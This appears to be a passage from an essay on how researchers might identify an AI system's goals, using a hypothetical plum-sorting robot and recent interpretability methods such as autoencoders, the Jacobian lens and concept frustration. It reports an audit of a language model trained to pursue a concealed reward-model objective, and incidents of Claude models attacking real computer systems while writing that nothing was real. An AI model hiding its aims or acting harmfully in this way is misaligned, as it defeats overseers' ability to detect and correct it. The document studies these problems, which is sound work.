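People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about sensible behaviour that they did not get from observation alone. Dennett's intentional stance includes some assumptions of this kind. It starts by treating the agent as rational, which rules out the interpretation that a robot that always takes bright plums wants dull ones. Dennett also argues that we have no reason to attribute a desire to stay put to a lectern, because doing so doesn't help us predict anything new. The same argument rules out the interpretation that a robot's only desire is to do exactly what it does.

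The inspector still has to decide whether the robot is pursuing brightness or misjudging ripeness. It is reasonable to assume that an ability the robot shows in one task is available in another, so the inspector could reward it separately for sorting plums by ripeness. If it sorts the ten troublesome pairs correctly and then goes back to packing the wrong plums, misjudgement becomes an unlikely explanation. It is still possible, because a network may have information that it uses for one task but not for another.

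The goals of more versatile agents may be easier to identify. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat could equally control the water level in a tank, so little about it makes its states concern heat. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it could work in fewer and fewer other roles. Similarly, a robot that can squeeze, weigh and taste plums as well as look at them gives observers more chances to find out which property it keeps choosing.

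### Tests that don't require people to see the feature

The inspector can also change something people don't notice and see whether the robot's choices change. For example, the inspector could cover some plums with a clear film that blocks ultraviolet, and others with a film that looks the same but lets it through, after confirming that people can't tell the films apart. If the robot reversed 30 of its 100 choices with the blocking film and only 2 with the other, it would have to be responding to something people couldn't see.

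The inspector would think of using that film only after suspecting ultraviolet light, but could use the recurring mistakes to search without suspecting any particular cause. The inspector could take a pair that the robot always gets wrong, replace half of the things in the scene that might be responsible, and check whether the mistake remains. Repeating this with whichever half contains the cause would find a single cause among 1,000 candidates in about ten rounds. The search would fail if the cause were spread across hundreds of small details, as the traces of recorded race in X-rays seem to be.

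None of these tests can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the test cases. If ripeness and brightness disagree in only one pair per thousand, a test with 100 pairs will contain no disagreement about 90% of the time. People may also overlook deviations that do appear because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, current monitoring relies on categories people can specify. They could easily mistake a deviation that fits none of these categories for an ordinary error.

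Sensitivity to an unseen feature also doesn't prove that the feature is part of the goal, since a robot that used ultraviolet brightness only as evidence of ripeness would respond to the film too. Adding a pressure sensor to its gripper could help show whether brightness is part of the goal or only evidence of ripeness, but only if the inspector can judge ripeness independently.

With enough recorded choices, people could train a second network to predict when the robot will deviate. Accurate predictions would be good evidence of a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and might let people stop the robot before it did damage. But unless people could work out what the second network had learned, they still wouldn't know what the robot's goal was.

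## Recognising such a goal from the system's internals

Engineers can examine the plum-picking robot's network as well as its behaviour. If the robot's goal depends on a feature that nobody can perceive, some part of the network must respond to that feature, and the engineers may be able to find that part without knowing what the feature is.

### Finding a representation before naming it

Designation (locating a representation and measuring its effects) often goes together with interpretation (saying what it stands for). For example, researchers located a direction in the activity of language models and identified it as controlling refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer requests, and adding it made them refuse more.

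Pierucci and colleagues propose a procedure for cases where people have no idea what to call it. Researchers first look for an internal structure that recurs across many inputs. They then change it and measure what happens. If $Z$ is the value of the structure and $Y$ is something the system does, the structure matters to $Y$ if

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \ne P(Y \mid do(Z = z)).$$

The word *do* means the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. $Y$ can be an odd property, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a", as long as researchers measure it the same way each time.

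A large enough change to any part of a network will disturb its output, so researchers need to compare the effect of shifting a feature with the effects of random shifts of the same size. Suppose the engineers shift feature 4,071 in the robot's network and the robot changes 30 of its 100 choices. If 99 shifts of the same size in random directions each change five choices or fewer, general disruption probably doesn't explain the result. Removing a feature can also be misleading. If its value normally stays close to 5, setting it to zero may put the network in a state it has never been in, rather than one in which the feature is absent.

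The researchers then repeat the test on fresh data, with the outcome chosen in advance. This matters because they may have searched many candidate structures. If 10,000 structures have no real effect and each has a 1% chance of passing each test by luck, about 100 will pass the first test, but only about one of those will also pass the second.

Pierucci and colleagues ask what the structure means only after this. A good candidate for an alien concept would have stable effects while people's attempts to label it kept failing or changing. They accept that such a candidate might still have an ordinary interpretation. The procedure can therefore show that a network relies on something people haven't named, but it can't show that naming it is impossible.

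Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of unfamiliar representations. One is a feature that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which would be easy to describe once found. Another is a set of internal states that a model treats as interchangeable in all its later computation, although nobody can work out what they have in common. They also imagine moving a model's activity gradually from "love" to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove. Any two points have a point halfway between them, so this one would be interesting only if the model used it for something.

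### Whether the tools find only what people can name

A network could represent things in an enormous number of ways, yet interpretability researchers keep finding concepts they already had. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. They argue that the search is biased because most of it starts from human labels.

The obvious test of this charge is a method that starts without labels. The best known is the *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a long list of directions $d_i$ and tries to rebuild a network's activity $h$ by adding up a few of them in amounts $s_i$. A common form of training minimises

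$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i s_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i| .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Neither rewards directions that people can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that unreadable directions would satisfy the training just as well.

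Many of the directions are readable even though the training did nothing to favour familiar concepts, which is decent evidence that such concepts are common in language models. But the labels are added afterwards. A person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and describes what they share. Researchers then check how well the description predicts the direction's activity on other inputs. Šekrst and Geld note that this check cannot distinguish a label that captures what a direction does from one that captures something correlated with it. In the original orchard, a direction for ultraviolet brightness would get the label "ripe plums", and that label would pass the check.

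So the charge of bias applies less to how sparse autoencoders find directions than to how people describe and select them. A fairer survey would draw directions at random, test which ones affect behaviour, and count how many of those have labels that fail on new cases. Even that count would need care, because an unreadable direction may be a by-product of the autoencoder rather than a concept that the network uses. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues on simple formal languages, in which some directions matched an understandable feature of the input but had little effect on the network's computation. The directions also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the autoencoder.

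### Turning internal activity into words

Two methods from 2026 translate a model's activity directly into language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives the activity $h$ from one layer at one point in a text and writes a short description of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activity. Its attempt is $\hat h$. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close. The researchers score the result by

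$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activity. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English. To make them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries Claude wrote of the preceding text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores kept rising. The current descriptions don't seem to contain much of a hidden code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

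An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Nobody had searched for such a feature, so the case partly answers the charge of search bias. But a verbaliser that can only write English will always give an English description, whether or not a good one exists.

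The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than particular claims, especially themes that recur over several neighbouring words.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the reconstructor can distinguish a true description from a false one. The true description of a state beat descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Changing one token (a word or part of a word) turned the rebuilt activity by 1.6 degrees, which is hard to detect because the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activity.

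Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does. A postcode, for example, identifies a street without describing its houses. A high reconstruction score is therefore better evidence that a description identifies the state than that it interprets the state correctly, even though the output looks like an interpretation.

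Some of the score may also come from repeating the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that reads the activity at 12 consecutive positions and scores about 0.8. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached 0.64. The quoting did not seem to make the descriptions less useful on the study's other tests, but it makes the score a less clear measure of how much of the model's thinking the descriptions capture.

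The other method is the *Jacobian lens*, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. It measures how a small change in activity at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the model's final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

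Multiplying the current activity by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual step for choosing words produces a ranked list of words that the activity disposes the model to say, now or later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying out a sentence about an old painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". The model then reported that it had thought of rugby.

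The researchers use the term *J-space* for the part of the model's activity that they can build from a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

### What the words leave out

The 20% to 40% missing in the first method and the 90% outside the J-space are not evidence of alien concepts. Suppose the robot's network stores a plum's redness as 0.8347 and the verbaliser writes "quite red". The reconstructor can't recover the exact number, so the score falls, even though redness is a familiar concept. The short descriptions (under 500 tokens) and the reconstructor's own mistakes also lower the score.

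The work on the Jacobian lens gives more direct evidence that familiar material fills much of the gap. The researchers recorded the activity that distinguished a request about one named concept from similar requests about 100 others. Typically, 6% to 7% of this activity lay in the J-space. When they replaced that part with the matching part for another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the much larger part outside the J-space had this effect only 5% of the time. The J-space therefore strongly affects what the model can report, but most of the activity associated with even an ordinary concept lies outside it.

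A model can also use a familiar concept when it isn't about to name it. When Claude continued a story set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. The sparse autoencoder directions they examined outside the J-space mostly tracked low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

None of this rules out alien concepts in the remainder. The basic lens ranks single tokens, so it cannot list a concept that has no word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some information into language. For instance, a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. The natural next step would be to look for recurring patterns in the reconstruction errors and test whether changing them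 changes what the model does.

### Detecting that a concept is missing

People might be able to tell that their concepts are incomplete before they know what to add. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But diving into the ocean shortens both, which the traveller can't make sense of without the concept of depth on a round Earth.

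Their method looks for contradictions of this kind between human concepts and a network's own directions. They train one model to predict an outcome using only human concepts, and use a sparse autoencoder to extract directions without labels. A third model, free to use anything in the network's activity, shows which differences matter for the prediction. The researchers weight all their comparisons by that importance. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between two human concepts, and let $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ be their similarities to the machine's direction $j$. The three are *frustrated* if

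$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12}) \ne \operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j}).$$

Suppose the inspector judges plums by ripeness and firmness, two opposing concepts with a similarity of −0.5. If a direction in the robot's network has a similarity of 0.5 to ripeness and 0.4 to firmness, it is positively related to both, even though they oppose each other. The size of this contradiction is the product of the two similarities, $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The method's output for each pair of human concepts is the largest contradiction it can find.

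In 50 simulations of each kind of world, the score was higher when the Earth was round than when it was flat. Without the weighting, the calculation could not distinguish the two. Parisini and colleagues also tried the method on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment opposed each other, but strong feeling accompanied both. The contradiction between positive and negative sentiment was larger when the researchers left strength of feeling out of the human concepts. Photographs of gulls and terns gave a similar result. The differences for headlines and photographs were both barely statistically significant, with a $p$-value of 0.0488.

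In these real-data tests, the researchers deliberately withheld a concept they already knew about. With an unknown concept, the method would identify a direction in the network, but someone would still have to work out what it meant. The method would also miss any concept that is consistent with the existing ones. In the original orchard, for example, plums that looked riper were also sweeter and brighter in ultraviolet. All three pairwise similarities would be positive, so ultraviolet brightness would cause no contradiction and the inspector would get no warning.

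### Teaching people a machine's concepts

If a network does use a concept that people lack, perhaps they can learn it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a precise standard for success. Let $m$ be the machine's way of getting from an input $x$ to a result, $h$ a person's way of reasoning, and $\tau$ a translation from the machine's terms to the person's. The machine is interpretable to that person if

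$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

for every input. In other words, translating the robot's verdict on a plum gives the same answer as translating its measurements of the plum and letting the person judge.

Under this definition, interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the person. Someone who learns a new way of reasoning can come to understand a machine they couldn't before. Barbiero and colleagues note that every function is interpretable in principle, given the right translation and the right reasoner, but humans may be unable to learn to reason that way. People also can't check every input, because even a picture of 100 black or white pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible versions.

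The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Nothing in its training led it to copy human ideas about chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in AlphaZero's network that separated the lines of play it chose from those it considered and rejected.

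They kept a direction only if it passed two tests. They tested whether it was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checking whether that version played better moves in other positions of the same kind. They tested whether it was new by comparing how well they could build the direction from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games and during human games. They discarded any direction they could build at least as well from the human games.

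Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. They could pick up the concepts from the moves without being given definitions.

The result is encouraging, but with only four players, who all went through the same stages, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style. The selection of concepts also limits what the experiment can show about alien ones, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker copy of AlphaZero could learn from examples. These were new to chess players, but a concept that people can learn from a few dozen moves is probably not beyond human understanding.

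In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts they want machines to learn. In their demonstrations, they add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word. One new word controls the length of the model's answers and another makes them more varied.

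The demonstrations show that a new word can control a model, but not that people can learn an unfamiliar concept this way, because length and variety are already familiar. A word for feature 4,071 would still let engineers record where the feature applied, discuss it and perhaps instruct the robot to ignore it. But they would understand the word only if they could apply it to a new plum without consulting the network. The grandmasters did something like this in chess. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture of explanatory optimism is that people could do it for every important machine concept, but this has not been proved.

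### An audit for a planted objective

Researchers have also practised searching a model for a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with a *reward model*, a learned evaluator that scores a language model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to find this aim.

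Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how researchers planted this aim in the model they later audited. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

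Three of the four teams discovered the aim. They had access to the model's internals and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. Access to more than behaviour evidently helped, although the training data may have helped more than the internals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by using AI agents as auditors. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activity and found phrases like "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help, because it had directions for particular quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that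 connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned reward models when taken from a layer just before the middle of the network, but only the individual biases when taken from a layer two-thirds of the way through.

The audit is good evidence that people can discover an aim that a model conceals. But this aim was easy to state in words. The model had read documents that described it in English, and the verbaliser began as a copy of that model, so it could already produce the right phrase. There might be no such phrase for a goal based on ultraviolet brightness in a robot that had never read about light, or for one based on a sum of forty thousand pixel comparisons. Auditors would then have a list of oddities and perhaps a direction that explained them, but no words for what the direction represented. The auditors in this case also knew that there was something to look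 for, which people examining an ordinary system do not.

### When a located representation is a goal

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar structure which influences a system's actions need not be a goal, so finding one is not enough to show that the system is trying to bring anything about. The structure might instead track an unnamed combination of how closely people are watching, which tools are available and how uncertain the outcome is.

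An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how hard it can be to recognise a goal from a model's internals. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then took the description of its activity, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activity. When they added the difference to the model's activity, it gave odd numbers much more often. They concluded that they had changed a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same thing would happen if the activity represented the instructions in the prompt, or just a tendency towards a certain output. The effect was also fragile and varied with small details of the prompt. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that the model would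 seek rewards elsewhere.

Another experiment comes closer to showing an aim, because the representation it changed concerned something the model had not yet done. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit" before it began writing that line. The researchers edited the plan to "mouse" in the same way. About half the time, the second line then ended differently, for instance with "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Still, this plan covered only one line of verse, which is much more limited than a goal that a system pursues across situations.

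Asking the system what it is trying to do may not reveal its goal either. Pierucci and colleagues discuss incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that nothing was real, despite plenty of evidence to the contrary. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote.

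Feature 4,071 in the plum robot might trigger a reflex, serve as evidence that a plum is ripe, or be the robot's goal. Engineers who have located the feature therefore need tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| What the engineers do | Reflex | Evidence of ripeness | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the feature's value for one plum | Robot reaches for that plum | Robot reaches for that plum | Robot reaches for that plum |
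| Disable the gripper but provide a net | Robot keeps trying to reach | Robot nets the plums it thinks are ripe | Robot nets the plums with the most of the feature |
| Let the robot learn that a spray raises the feature without ripening the plum | Robot goes on reaching for sprayed plums | Robot stops trusting the feature in sprayed plums | Robot starts spraying plums |

The first row is the usual intervention experiment, which can't distinguish the three explanations. The second distinguishes a reflex from the other two, but may not distinguish those two from each other, because plums with a lot of the feature are usually ripe. The third does distinguish those two, as long as the robot has learned what the spray does.

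Access to the internals makes these tests stronger. When the robot picks up the spray, engineers can check whether its network predicts that the plums will have more of the feature afterwards. They can then lower that prediction without changing what the robot sees now. If the robot puts the spray down, its plan depended on the feature it expected to get. If the same change also stops it from opening a gate to reach brighter trees, or from swapping its crate for a brighter one, all three actions probably serve a single aim. If each action depends on a different part of the network, the robot may have several habits instead.

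The engineers also have to intervene on whatever guides the robot's actions, which may not be its evaluator. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the wall that its evaluator scored highly.

The engineers can run all of these tests without knowing that feature 4,071 is ultraviolet brightness. But they do have to come up with new ways for the robot to get more of the feature, which is difficult when they can't see it. They could run the robot's own network on thousands of recorded scenes and note which objects and actions raise the feature's activation. They should use ordinary scenes, because a program that designs a picture to maximize the activation might produce something like the noise that fools image classifiers, which would teach them more about the network's flaws than about the robot's goal.
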